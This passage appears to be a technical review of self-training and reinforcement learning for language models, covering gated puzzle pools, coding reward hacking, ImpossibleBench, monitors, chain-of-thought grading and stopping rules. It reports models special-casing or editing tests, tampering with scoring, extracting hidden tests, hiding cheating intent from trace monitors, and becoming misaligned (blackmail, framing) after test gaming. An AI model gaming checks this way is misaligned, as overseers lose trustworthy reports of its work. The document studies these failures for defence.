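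After this training, the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, although it had practiced only on programs. Llama 3.1 8B gained just 3.2 points overall, compared with 4.5 from a method that used human-written problems. Because Qwen2.5 models improve readily under almost any reward, the Llama result is probably the better guide to what models learned from the puzzles. Zhao and colleagues' description of the method as using no data applies only to the training loop. The Qwen models had already trained on enormous amounts of text, including some of the MATH questions that the researchers used to test them.

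### Seven combinations of reward and gate

In Absolute Zero, Python supplies the true answers for the reward and determines which puzzles enter the pool. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two roles to see which one keeps training stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs that it wrote itself. They built a second version of the task in an invented language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, ADD(x, MUL(y, y)) gives 7 when x is 3 and y is 2. A program in this language always has exactly one output, and the model can't have seen the language before.

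The gate admits a Python program to the pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. If the gate is off, any program that the system can read from the model's reply enters the pool, even if it fails to run.

The solver earns a reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts. In the second case, the reward is the fraction of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer earns more when the solver does badly, judged against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. The table gives the share of test questions the model answered correctly after training.

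| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
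| *Untrained model* | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

Pu and colleagues found that on Python, training succeeded with the gate on and collapsed with it off under every reward they tried, including one based on the true output. With the gate on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding the true output.

To track the collapse, they measured the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy. If 12 of 16 attempts give the same wrong output and four give the right one, the average reward is 0.625 and accuracy is 0.25, so the gap is 0.375. If all 16 give the same wrong output, the gap is 1. Without the gate, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps on Python, which means the attempts in almost every group agreed on a wrong answer. Computing the gap requires true answers, but only for a sample of the training questions.

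The two solver rewards seem to fail for different reasons. Rewarding agreement teaches the solver to give matching answers whether or not they are correct, as in SRT, and this happened in both Python and the invented language. The solver rewarded for the true output collapsed only on Python. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer filling the pool with programs that have no definite output, for example because the output depends on the order in which Python lists a set.

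That explains why the solver stopped learning, but it doesn't fully explain why its score fell from 0.14 to almost zero, since random rewards left many models roughly where they started. The solver may have learned a stock reply that suited the faulty programs. In the invented language, the gate also made much less difference to solvers rewarded for the true output. They scored 0.58 without the gate and 0.61 with it, a gap smaller than the standard error of about four points on that 150-question test.

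Pu and colleagues also report the paradox that a proposer scored against true outputs made the collapse faster on Python when the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement. They argue that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver could more easily reach a false consensus. I find this explanation unconvincing because they argue elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs. The results on the invented language also give it little support, since the model ended at 0.38 with the proposer scored against true outputs and at 0.18 with the other one.

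### A leaking gate

A working gate will let some bad programs through, so Pu and colleagues tested partial failure. When a program failed the check, they admitted it anyway with probability $\varepsilon$, and they varied $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 in runs where neither reward used true outputs.

The leak rate is not the share of bad programs in the pool. If a fraction $v$ of the proposed programs is valid and the gate is the only filter, the bad share is

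$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-v)}{v + \varepsilon(1-v)}.$$

If a gate lets through 5% of invalid programs, 4.8% of the pool is bad when half of the proposed programs are valid, and 16.7% is bad when only a fifth are. A gate can therefore become less effective during training, even if its rules stay the same, because the proposer writes more invalid programs.

At a 5% leak, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training questions rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy on Python output prediction fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak, but it fell to 0.004 at 40%.

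This collapse did not show up in a combined score that included easier and less closely related questions. At the 40% leak, the combined score was 0.329, slightly above its value of 0.313 before training. If it were an equal average of three tests, and one fell from 0.14 to 0.004, the other two would each have had to gain about nine points. The combined score fell below its starting value only at a 70% leak.

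The run with a strict gate reached a combined score of 0.619. Compared with that, a score of 0.329 would have shown a developer that something was badly wrong, but a developer who has made only one run cannot make the comparison. The separate test on the type of question used in training needs no second run. It complements the out-of-domain tests used with ReST-EM, which check for damage elsewhere.

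The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. Yet a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm to test accuracy. A leak that starts later should do less damage, so results probably vary considerably between runs. These experiments therefore don't establish that a 20% leak rate is safe.

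### How far the gate result generalizes

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability whatever the reward. SRT is a counterexample to that general claim. Its training pool was in effect already gated, because people wrote the DAPO problems and the answers are definite, yet the model still collapsed when it was rewarded for agreement. Rentschler and Roberts's model also collapsed on ordinary GSM8K problems.

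The gated runs in *Survive or Collapse* may have ended too early to show the same failure. They used eight questions per step for at most 700 steps, or 5,600 questions, while SRT on DAPO peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. The gated runs also used a KL penalty ten times as strong as SRT's. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the pool, mainly because the rest were too easy or too hard, so the solver was largely practicing on old questions. A small, repeated set of questions also kept SRT stable on AIME 2024. The ungated Python runs with agreement rewards collapsed after about 1,600 questions, so the gate clearly delays the collapse, but longer runs would be needed to show whether it prevents it.

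The evidence also comes from one model with 4 billion parameters and two tasks where a computer can check every question in seconds. Larger models might take longer to collapse, as they seemed to in R-Zero, or they might find subtler ways to exploit a weak gate. No program can confirm that a medical question, or one that asks for a proof in ordinary language, has a single definite answer. R-Zero's gate therefore relies on agreement among the Solver's own answers, so an error the Solver repeats distorts both the gate and the label.

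People can supply part of the missing check. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) modifies R-Zero by showing the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixing human questions of medium difficulty into the Solver's training. New questions from outside would also help with a problem Pu and colleagues observed, that learning stalled when the proposer ran out of suitable questions. They suggest adding outside questions periodically instead of relaxing the gate, because none of the ways of relaxing it that they tried improved the model.

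## Coding models that pass the tests without solving the task

Absolute Zero could rely on Python because running a program shows exactly what it outputs. Tests are a weaker check when the model has to write the program. They cover only a few of the possible inputs, and an AI agent working on a software project can often read the test files and sometimes edit them.

### Passing without solving

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the number of days in February of a given year. It can see three tests, which expect 29 for the year 2000, 28 for 2023 and 29 for 2024. This function passes all three:

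```python
def days_in_february(year):
    if year in (2000, 2024):
        return 29
    return 28
```

The function lists the expected answers instead of computing them, which programmers call special-casing. Two hidden tests, which the model cannot read, check the years 1900 and 2028. The function correctly returns 28 for 1900, but it also returns 28 for 2028, a leap year, when the correct answer is 29.

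A failed hidden test doesn't show why the code is wrong. Another attempt might return 29 for every year divisible by 4. It would pass the three visible tests and fail the hidden test for 1900, which was not a leap year, but this could be an honest mistake about the calendar. For this reason *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 study of how reward hacking emerges, has a monitor read the solution and both sets of tests to judge whether the model gamed them, rather than treating a failed hidden test as proof. The study also computes its hacking rate only among solutions that pass the visible tests, since a model too weak to pass any would otherwise appear not to cheat at all.

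A model can also alter the tests, for example by deleting one, changing its expected value, or ending the program before the test makes its comparison. It can also copy a solution from the project's later history or the web, or it may have memorized one during training, as with the leaked SWE-bench fixes. Hidden tests don't detect a copied solution, because the copied code is correct.

Test gaming gets through an answer filter more easily than guessing does. If a model guesses blindly among five options, STaR's filter cuts the odds that a trace is unsound by a factor of five. But a function that special-cases the visible tests always passes them. If honest attempts pass 40% of the time, the ratio $g/a$ is 1/0.4, and filtering multiplies the odds that an attempt is a shortcut by 2.5. A shortcut used in 5% of attempts then makes up about 12% of the attempts the developer keeps.

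### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how readily models take such shortcuts by giving them coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 created these tests by modifying those of two existing benchmarks. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, for example requiring a function to return 3 when the correct result is 2. The "conflicting" version adds a test that repeats an existing call but expects a different result, so no ordinary function can pass both. The model is told to stop and report a flawed test, so a pass indicates a shortcut.

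The benchmark has 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each in a one-off and a conflicting version. Models could read and edit the tests and received feedback after each failed submission. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. OpenAI's o3 passed 49% of the conflicting versions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. Gaming was much rarer on the self-contained LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 3 of the 103 one-off versions (2.9%).

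The 76% figure needs some caution, because a model that passes a one-off task may sometimes have taken the altered test as a clarification of the task description. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the original programmers' fix fails each altered SWE-bench test, but this does not show that the description rules out the new expected value. Descriptions of real software problems often leave details open, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found. A model is much less likely to have read the tests this way on conflicting tasks, where the same call has to give two different results.

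Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, despite an explicit instruction not to. GPT-5 and o3 did this too, but they also wrote code that cheated without editing the tests. GPT-5 once created a value that counts as equal to any text, so that two contradictory comparisons both succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once added a counter that made a function return a different result the second time a test called it.

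Small changes to the instructions could greatly change how often models gamed the tests. On conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, though o3 still gamed 33% of the tests under the strictest wording. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and stopped models from editing the tests, but not from special-casing them.

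Zhong and colleagues' most informative change was to let models end a task by flagging it for a person. In the main experiments, the instructions told a model to stop if it found a flawed test, but the system kept returning failed results and asking for another attempt. With the option to flag, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. For the OpenAI models, the original rates therefore partly reflect the pressure of repeated requests to try again with no way to end the task, a setup that resembles reinforcement learning more than ordinary use.

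These rates measure how often models cheat when they cannot succeed honestly, not how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark is still in use, and *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a paper on the effects of rewarding misbehavior during training, includes instructions for both of the benchmark's task sets.

Training sets also contain tasks that are impossible by accident, because a test rejects every reasonable solution or the description omits something the test requires. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that explores each software task and judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Measured against human labels, the version that best judged whether tests matched instructions scored 81 out of 100 on that task and 91 on clarity. These are F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms.

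Bad tasks made up a much larger share of the tasks a Qwen model never solved than of those it often solved. Filtering out the bad tasks before reinforcement learning improved scores on two versions of SWE-bench and left scores on a third version about the same. A developer should therefore check the tests of a never-solved task before treating it as hard, and should check how the model passes them if it suddenly starts to.

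### What training on bad tests teaches

Rewarding a model for gaming tests can also change how it behaves outside coding. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained in exploitable coding environments went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated the effect with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

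The training environment, built on ImpossibleBench, used 103 LiveCodeBench problems with incorrect tests. The prompt hinted at ways to game the tests, such as exiting the program early or listing the expected outputs. The models were then trained with GRPO for 24 steps. An honest solution fails these tests, so when one attempt in a group games them successfully, GRPO reinforces that attempt and discourages the honest ones. By the end, the models that had learned to game the tests did so in nearly every attempt.

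Jose and Stastny measured misalignment, meaning harmful or deceptive behavior, by averaging ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that staged conversations designed to provoke such behavior. The other two came from fictional office scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In the other, the model was a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

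Misalignment rose as the models learned to game the tests, with no similar rise in runs where they never learned to. This timing supports a causal link, as does the lower misalignment in a control run that used the same problems with the weaknesses patched. Five unprotected runs finished with average scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse.

Two countermeasures kept misalignment low. Patching the environment removed the opportunity to game the tests. Inoculation prompting leaves the weakness in place but tells the model during training that exploiting it is acceptable. One such prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained this way still gamed the tests, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to do so. The evidence for inoculation is mixed. In a 2026 replication cited by Jose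 and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

A third countermeasure backfired. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then endorsed this view, even under hostile questioning. But after learning to game the tests, it was more misaligned than the unprotected models, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. The difference has a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible in an exact test comparing five runs with four.

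The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but it gives little evidence of how much gaming is needed to cause it. The prompts suggested the shortcuts, and every problem had bad tests, whereas an ordinary coding dataset has some bad tests among many sound ones. Inoculation does not fix inflated scores, because the model keeps gaming the tests. Patching addresses both problems, but only for weaknesses that the developer has found.

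### Reviewing the action log

Some weaknesses can be found only by looking at what the model did. A coding agent's action log records the commands it ran, the files it opened and edited, and the websites it visited. The Qwen team ran an automated review of such logs from reinforcement learning on software tasks. The table lists some of the behaviors the review found, the percentage of attempts that showed each one, and the percentage of those attempts that passed the tests.

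| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| *All attempts* | 100 | 60.0 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Tampering with the scoring system | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Retrieving a stored solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7 | 47.3 |

The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. It takes the below-average pass rates as a sign that these precautions made most shortcuts less rewarding. Another explanation is that agents tamper with the scoring system mainly when they are stuck, in which case a 41.5% pass rate could still be well above what they would have achieved honestly on the same tasks. Comparing attempts at the same task with and without tampering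 would help distinguish between these explanations.

Retrieval of a stored solution occurred in 4.3% of all attempts but in 5.2% of those that passed, so a reward based only on the tests would slightly favor it.

The Qwen team then added a monitor to the training loop. It searches each log for known patterns, such as opening the original programmers' fix, and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each stretch of training, another model reviews a new sample of logs, focusing on attempts that passed or triggered the monitor. The team adds any recurring new shortcut to the monitor's list of patterns. The next table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the other two.

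| Share of attempts, in % | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| All passes | 68.8 | 61.1 |

More than 40% of the passes by the model trained without the monitor involved a flagged shortcut. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would still have chosen that model, because its rate was nearly eight points higher.

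The 20-point rise in clean passes probably overstates how much better the monitored model is at programming. The unmonitored model might have been able to solve some of the tasks for which it looked up an answer, but those tasks don't count as clean passes. The same monitor was used for both the training penalty and the final measurement, so the results leave out any shortcut it cannot recognize. Testing both models with no history to search and no internet access would give a fairer comparison.

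In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B according to whether the model had tried a shortcut, counting shortcuts that failed. Their detector uses both the model's internal states as it writes and features of the finished files. Among attempts at the same problem, its AUROC averaged 99.7%. Strongly penalizing the attempts it flagged during GRPO training cut the share of passing solutions that used shortcuts from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model kept producing correct solutions without shortcuts.

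The size of the penalty matters because detectors miss some cases. Suppose a shortcut always passes the tests and earns 1, but the monitor catches a fraction $c$ of shortcuts and gives those a reward of $-P$. The average reward for a shortcut is then

$$(1-c) - cP.$$

If the monitor catches half of the shortcuts and only withholds their reward ($P=0$), a shortcut still earns 0.5 on average, while honest attempts earn 0.4 if they pass 40% of the time. With $P=1$, the shortcut's average reward falls to zero. A larger penalty also lowers the reward for honest solutions that the monitor wrongly flags, so the developer needs to know the false-alarm rate.

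ImpossibleBench is useful for measuring how often monitors catch cheating because every passing solution is known to have cheated. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read transcripts of successful cheating. The models caught 86–89% of cases on the LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks, so an unflagged transcript does not prove that the model solved the task honestly.

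### Keeping reasoning traces out of the reward

A monitor can also read the reasoning trace, where a model sometimes writes that it intends to cheat. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls such a model more "monitorable" than one that leaves the intention out. Penalizing the model whenever its trace contains such a statement can remove the statement without stopping the cheating.

Training reinforces the trace of a rewarded attempt along with its code. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task with faulty tests. Four try to solve the task as intended and fail the tests. The other four pass by gaming the tests, which is explicit in three of the traces but not in the fourth. If the reward depends only on the tests, GRPO gives all four gaming attempts an advantage of +1.

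Now suppose a grader reads the traces and cancels the reward of any attempt in which the model admits to gaming. Only the silent attempt keeps its reward. Its advantage rises to +2.65, and the other seven attempts, including the honest ones, get −0.38. Training now favors gaming that the trace does not mention. A penalty based on the action log would treat the four gaming attempts alike, as long as the log recorded the gaming.

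OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Graders should still penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. OpenAI also recommends storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and using live monitoring that can pause a run.

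A developer can break the rule about traces by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had access to traces during some of the training of its recent models. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the traces less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI has released tests of how well a monitor can detect a model's behavior from its traces, and has added results for several older models to those models' published documentation. Repeating such tests during training could show whether the traces are becoming less informative.

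The rule conflicts with the step-by-step rewards that Ding and colleagues and Mang and colleagues used to reduce flawed reasoning in mathematics. If a developer grades the whole trace this way, a tidy trace becomes weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because training has rewarded tidiness. As a compromise, the developer could have the model write a separate solution for the grader and leave the reasoning before it ungraded.

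### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Test gaming also makes it harder to measure a finished model's capability. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, and detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

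In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used code concealed in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. Hidden tests are therefore a safeguard only if the agent has no way to access them, and an environment that returns results after each submission may provide a way.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

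| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same. For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure puts the model's 50% time horizon above 16 hours.

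Each method also measures something somewhat different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solved tasks within the rules, but it may understate what the model could do, since it might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Leaving the cheating attempts out makes no assumption about them, but for Sol it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. Counting them as successes credits the model with tasks it did not solve.

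METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how much a model cheats, which agrees with the ImpossibleBench results. A score from such an evaluation is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also gives the cheating rate, the instructions and the result under each way of counting.

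METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, and it credits OpenAI with not training against the reasoning trace. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. If a later model appears to cheat much less, it may be more honest, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says outside testers cannot tell which from a test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

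## When to stop: coding runs that improved and then collapsed

A coding model that games its tests keeps its pass rate high, but training can also fail more visibly, with the pass rate rising and then falling. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming problems, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. In one run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200, although the type of problem and the reward stayed the same. Stopping at step 50 would have preserved the improvement and avoided three-quarters of the computation, but it is difficult to recognize the right moment to stop during training.

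### One long run

Lin used REINFORCE, a basic update that weights each attempt by its reward. Lin argues that the runs collapsed because training first strengthens coding habits the model already has, then narrows the model to a few patterns that happened to earn rewards. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it because they did not track how varied the programs were during training.

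The measurements are also very noisy. At each step, pass@1 is the share of 16 attempts that succeed on a single randomly chosen problem, so 25% means 4 successes and 81% means 13. Two readings can differ just because one problem is easier. Lin averages over five steps to follow trends, and a long stretch near zero is unlikely to be bad luck, but several of the paper's comparisons rest on single readings.

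Lin tested whether a KL penalty prevents collapse by training the model for three runs of 50 steps in a row, once without a penalty, once with a weight of 0.05, and once with a weight that rose from 0.01 to 0.03. Every run peaked at 94% or higher. The table gives the first and last readings of each run, in percent.

| Penalty | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 → 6 | 63 → 75 | 69 → 22 |
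| Constant | 25 → 7 | 56 → 10 | 75 → 8 |
| Rising | 31 → 0 | 63 → 6 | 63 → 0 |

Lin concludes that the penalty makes matters worse by tying the model to the damaged version left by the previous run. That can't explain the first run, which had no damaged version before it. Lin also says that each run began from the previous run's checkpoint, yet in the table five of the six later runs started 49 to 65 points above where the run before had ended. Either the readings mostly reflect which problem came up, or the later runs started from better checkpoints than Lin's explanation assumes. The experiment gives developers no reason to rely on a KL penalty and only weak evidence that the penalty does harm.

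Lin also restarted training from steps 50, 100 and 150 of the long run and continued each restart for 20 steps. The restarts ended at 81%, 77% and 0%, but their average accuracy over the 20 steps hardly differed, at 27%, 31% and 24%. Lin takes the final readings as proof that the choice of checkpoint matters enormously, but the averages draw on 20 times as many attempts.

### Ten short runs in a row

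Most of Lin's experiments chain ten runs of 20 steps, with each run starting from a checkpoint of the previous one. Lin compares three ways of controlling such a chain.

The first, called CARE, acts between runs. It records how earlier runs went and compares each run's final score with its peak. Depending on the result, it repeats the same training, starts a shorter trial run, or rejects the strategy. In each case, the next run starts from the peak checkpoint.

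The second is early stopping. If run $c$ reached its highest score at step $s_c$, the next run starts from the checkpoint saved at that step and has a budget of

$$T_{c+1} = \min\big(20,\ \max(8,\ s_c + 3)\big)$$

steps. After a run that peaked at step 9, for example, the next run starts from the step-9 checkpoint and lasts 12 steps. The three extra steps leave room for improvement. If the 12-step run is still at its best on the last step, the following run gets 15. The rule doesn't halt a run as soon as its score drops. It lets the run use up its budget, then discards whatever came after the peak.

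The third replaces REINFORCE with GRPO. The table gives accuracy at the end of the tenth run. Each chain used a different random seed.

| Method | Final accuracy, in % | 95% interval | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8 | 5.2 to 18.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE with memory between runs (CARE) | 13.8 | 2.8 to 27.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2 | 14.1 to 28.0 | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7 | 15.7 to 25.1 | 5 |
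| GRPO with memory between runs | 20.4 | 10.9 to 28.6 | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0 | 0.0 to 28.1 | 3 |

The untrained model scored 25.0% on the paper's held-out Python problems, so none of these methods improved on that score on average, and at best they limited the decline.

The damage Lin measured depends on the test problems. After five plain REINFORCE runs, models averaged 12.3% on one set of held-out Python problems and 41.5% on another. An untrained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 25 points higher than they did on the first set and 7 points lower on the second. Lin warns against comparing the two sets. The paper gives no score for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model on the second set, so readers can't tell whether training helped there.

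### What three chains can show

Early stopping has the highest average in the table, but that average comes from only three chains. Lin's intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws the results at random, with replacement, and averages each redraw. With three results, a redraw contains only the lowest one 3.7% of the time (1 in 27). Because that is more than 2.5%, the lower end of the 95% interval is the lowest result, and the upper end is likewise the highest. The range of three independent results contains the true median only 75% of the time. A standard t-interval from the same results would run from about 4% to 40%.

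Lin's results with CARE show that comparing methods on only three chains can be misleading. After three seeds, CARE appeared to beat plain REINFORCE by 14.1 points, but most of that lead came from a single strong chain, and two more seeds cut the lead to 2 points. Of the four CARE chains for which Lin lists final scores, one finished at 37.2% and the other three below 5%.

The gap between each run's peak and its end is also weak evidence of collapse, because noise alone could produce all of it. The gap averaged 17.6 points with REINFORCE and 16.5 with GRPO, and Lin concludes that both methods collapse within runs. But suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 17% throughout a 20-step run. With 16 attempts per reading, chance gives each reading a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the highest of 20 readings would average about 17 points above the true accuracy. Noise could also explain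 Lin's finding that, on average, 78% of the drop from peak to end happens in a single step.

If many of the peaks are due to chance, the early-stopping rule often keeps a checkpoint that is no better than its neighbors. The rule may help simply because the final model gets much less training. It shortened the average run from 20 steps to about 11 and then discarded the steps after the peak. The untrained model scored 25%, so any method that trains less should finish closer to 25%. Running plain REINFORCE for the same number of retained steps would test this.

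In the paper, carrying the peak checkpoint forward without shortening the runs gave erratic results. One chain of ten runs finished at 25.9%, while chains of three runs averaged 0.4%.

Adding early stopping to GRPO improved two of three chains by about 3 points each, compared with GRPO alone on the same seeds. The third chain reached 64.8% in its seventh run, but in its tenth it peaked at 35% and ended at zero, which pulled the average down to 17.0%. Under the early-stopping rule, an eleventh run would have started from the 35% checkpoint, so the reported average understates what a developer following the rule would have kept. But that checkpoint was selected because it scored highest, so its true accuracy may be lower than 35%.

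The evidence for GRPO is stronger than the evidence for early stopping, with five chains and a clearer pattern. The average score at the end of a run fell from 19% to 15% over the ten REINFORCE runs but rose from 19% to 21% with GRPO. GRPO's advantage did not clearly extend to the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, where it finished at 6.8%, plain REINFORCE at 4.9%, early stopping at 8.2% and CARE at 9.5%. Lin considers CARE's lead over plain REINFORCE at this size the strongest evidence for memory between runs, since the bootstrap interval for the difference is 0.4 to 8.9 points. A t-interval from the same five pairs of chains would be about −2 to 12 points, which includes zero.

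### A rule that needs no labels

Lin's rule depends on tests that identify correct programs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a stopping rule for loops that have no answer key. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested contamination detectors.) They measure how much each round's text differs from the previous round's, and stop when almost nothing new appears.

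After each round, they train a fresh copy of Pythia-160M, a very small language model, for one pass on that round's questions and answers. They score each text in round $t$ by its loss (the average negative log-probability per token) under the small model trained on round $t-1$. $\bar\ell(\mathcal{D}_t)$ is the average loss of the texts in round $t$.

The learnable information gain of round $t$ is the average cost of the new round's texts minus the average cost of the old round's texts, both under the same small model:

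$$C_t = \bar\ell(\mathcal{D}_t) - \bar\ell(\mathcal{D}_{t-1}).$$

For example, if a small model's loss is 1.20 per token on the old texts and 1.26 on the new ones, the gain is 0.06. The small model predicts all text imperfectly, and subtracting its loss on the old texts cancels much of that error.

The loop stops when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two consecutive rounds. Suppose the gains are 0.50, 0.20, 0.04, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02. The threshold is then 0.05, so the loop stops after round 6. The dip in round 3 doesn't stop it because the gain recovers in round 4.

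If the small model fitted the old round perfectly, the gain would equal

$$C_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1}),$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of texts in round $t$ and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of variety, both averaged per token. The KL term is never negative for texts of similar length, but the change in entropy can be. In a simplified case, the old round's outputs are split evenly between two equally likely tokens, and the new round contains only one of them. The KL term is then 0.69 and the change in entropy is −0.69, so the gain is zero, even though half the variety has disappeared. The rule can therefore detect a loop that is narrowing as well as one that is repeating itself.

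However, new text can be bad. The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on majority votes ended up writing almost random text before a fixed answer. Random text is hard to predict, so the gain would probably have risen in the round when such text first appeared.

### Fifteen rounds of self-training

To test the measure, Wang and colleagues ran a loop based on R-Zero for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base and MATH. The gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. Pass@8 dropped from 75.4% to 55.6% over the same period, so the model was losing the ability to solve some problems, not just becoming less consistent.

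The one-round warning is imprecise. Accuracy was 41.6% in round 2, 42.3% in round 3 and 43.0% in round 4, and on 500 problems these differences are too small to identify the peak round. The paper also dates the decline inconsistently, to round 4 onward in one passage and to round 9 in another. The later date would put the signal six rounds ahead of the decline, but that is too long, because the paper's checkpoint results show accuracy already at 38.3% in round 8, nearly five points below the peak.

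The paper is also unclear about which loop this was. The main text calls it R-Zero, while an appendix describes a simplified version that checked answers against the correct ones. A separate R-Zero run in the same paper peaked in round 9.

A more useful test compared stopping rules on six loops, each trained for 15 rounds. Validation stopping halts once accuracy on held-out problems has not improved for two rounds, then returns to the best checkpoint. The table gives averages over the six loops.

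| Rule | Accuracy of the chosen checkpoint, in % | Round chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the final round | 39.0 | 15.0 |
| Information gain | 46.3 | 6.3 |
| Validation stopping | 47.0 | 7.7 |
| Best checkpoint on the test itself | 47.2 | 7.7 |

The information-gain rule avoided most of the damage without any labels. It did worse than validation stopping on five of the six loops and tied on the other, but it used roughly a third fewer training rounds. Validation stopping has to continue for two rounds past the checkpoint it returns, or to about round 9.7 on average. Fitting the small model and scoring the texts added only about 4% to the compute needed to train a model with 4 billion parameters.

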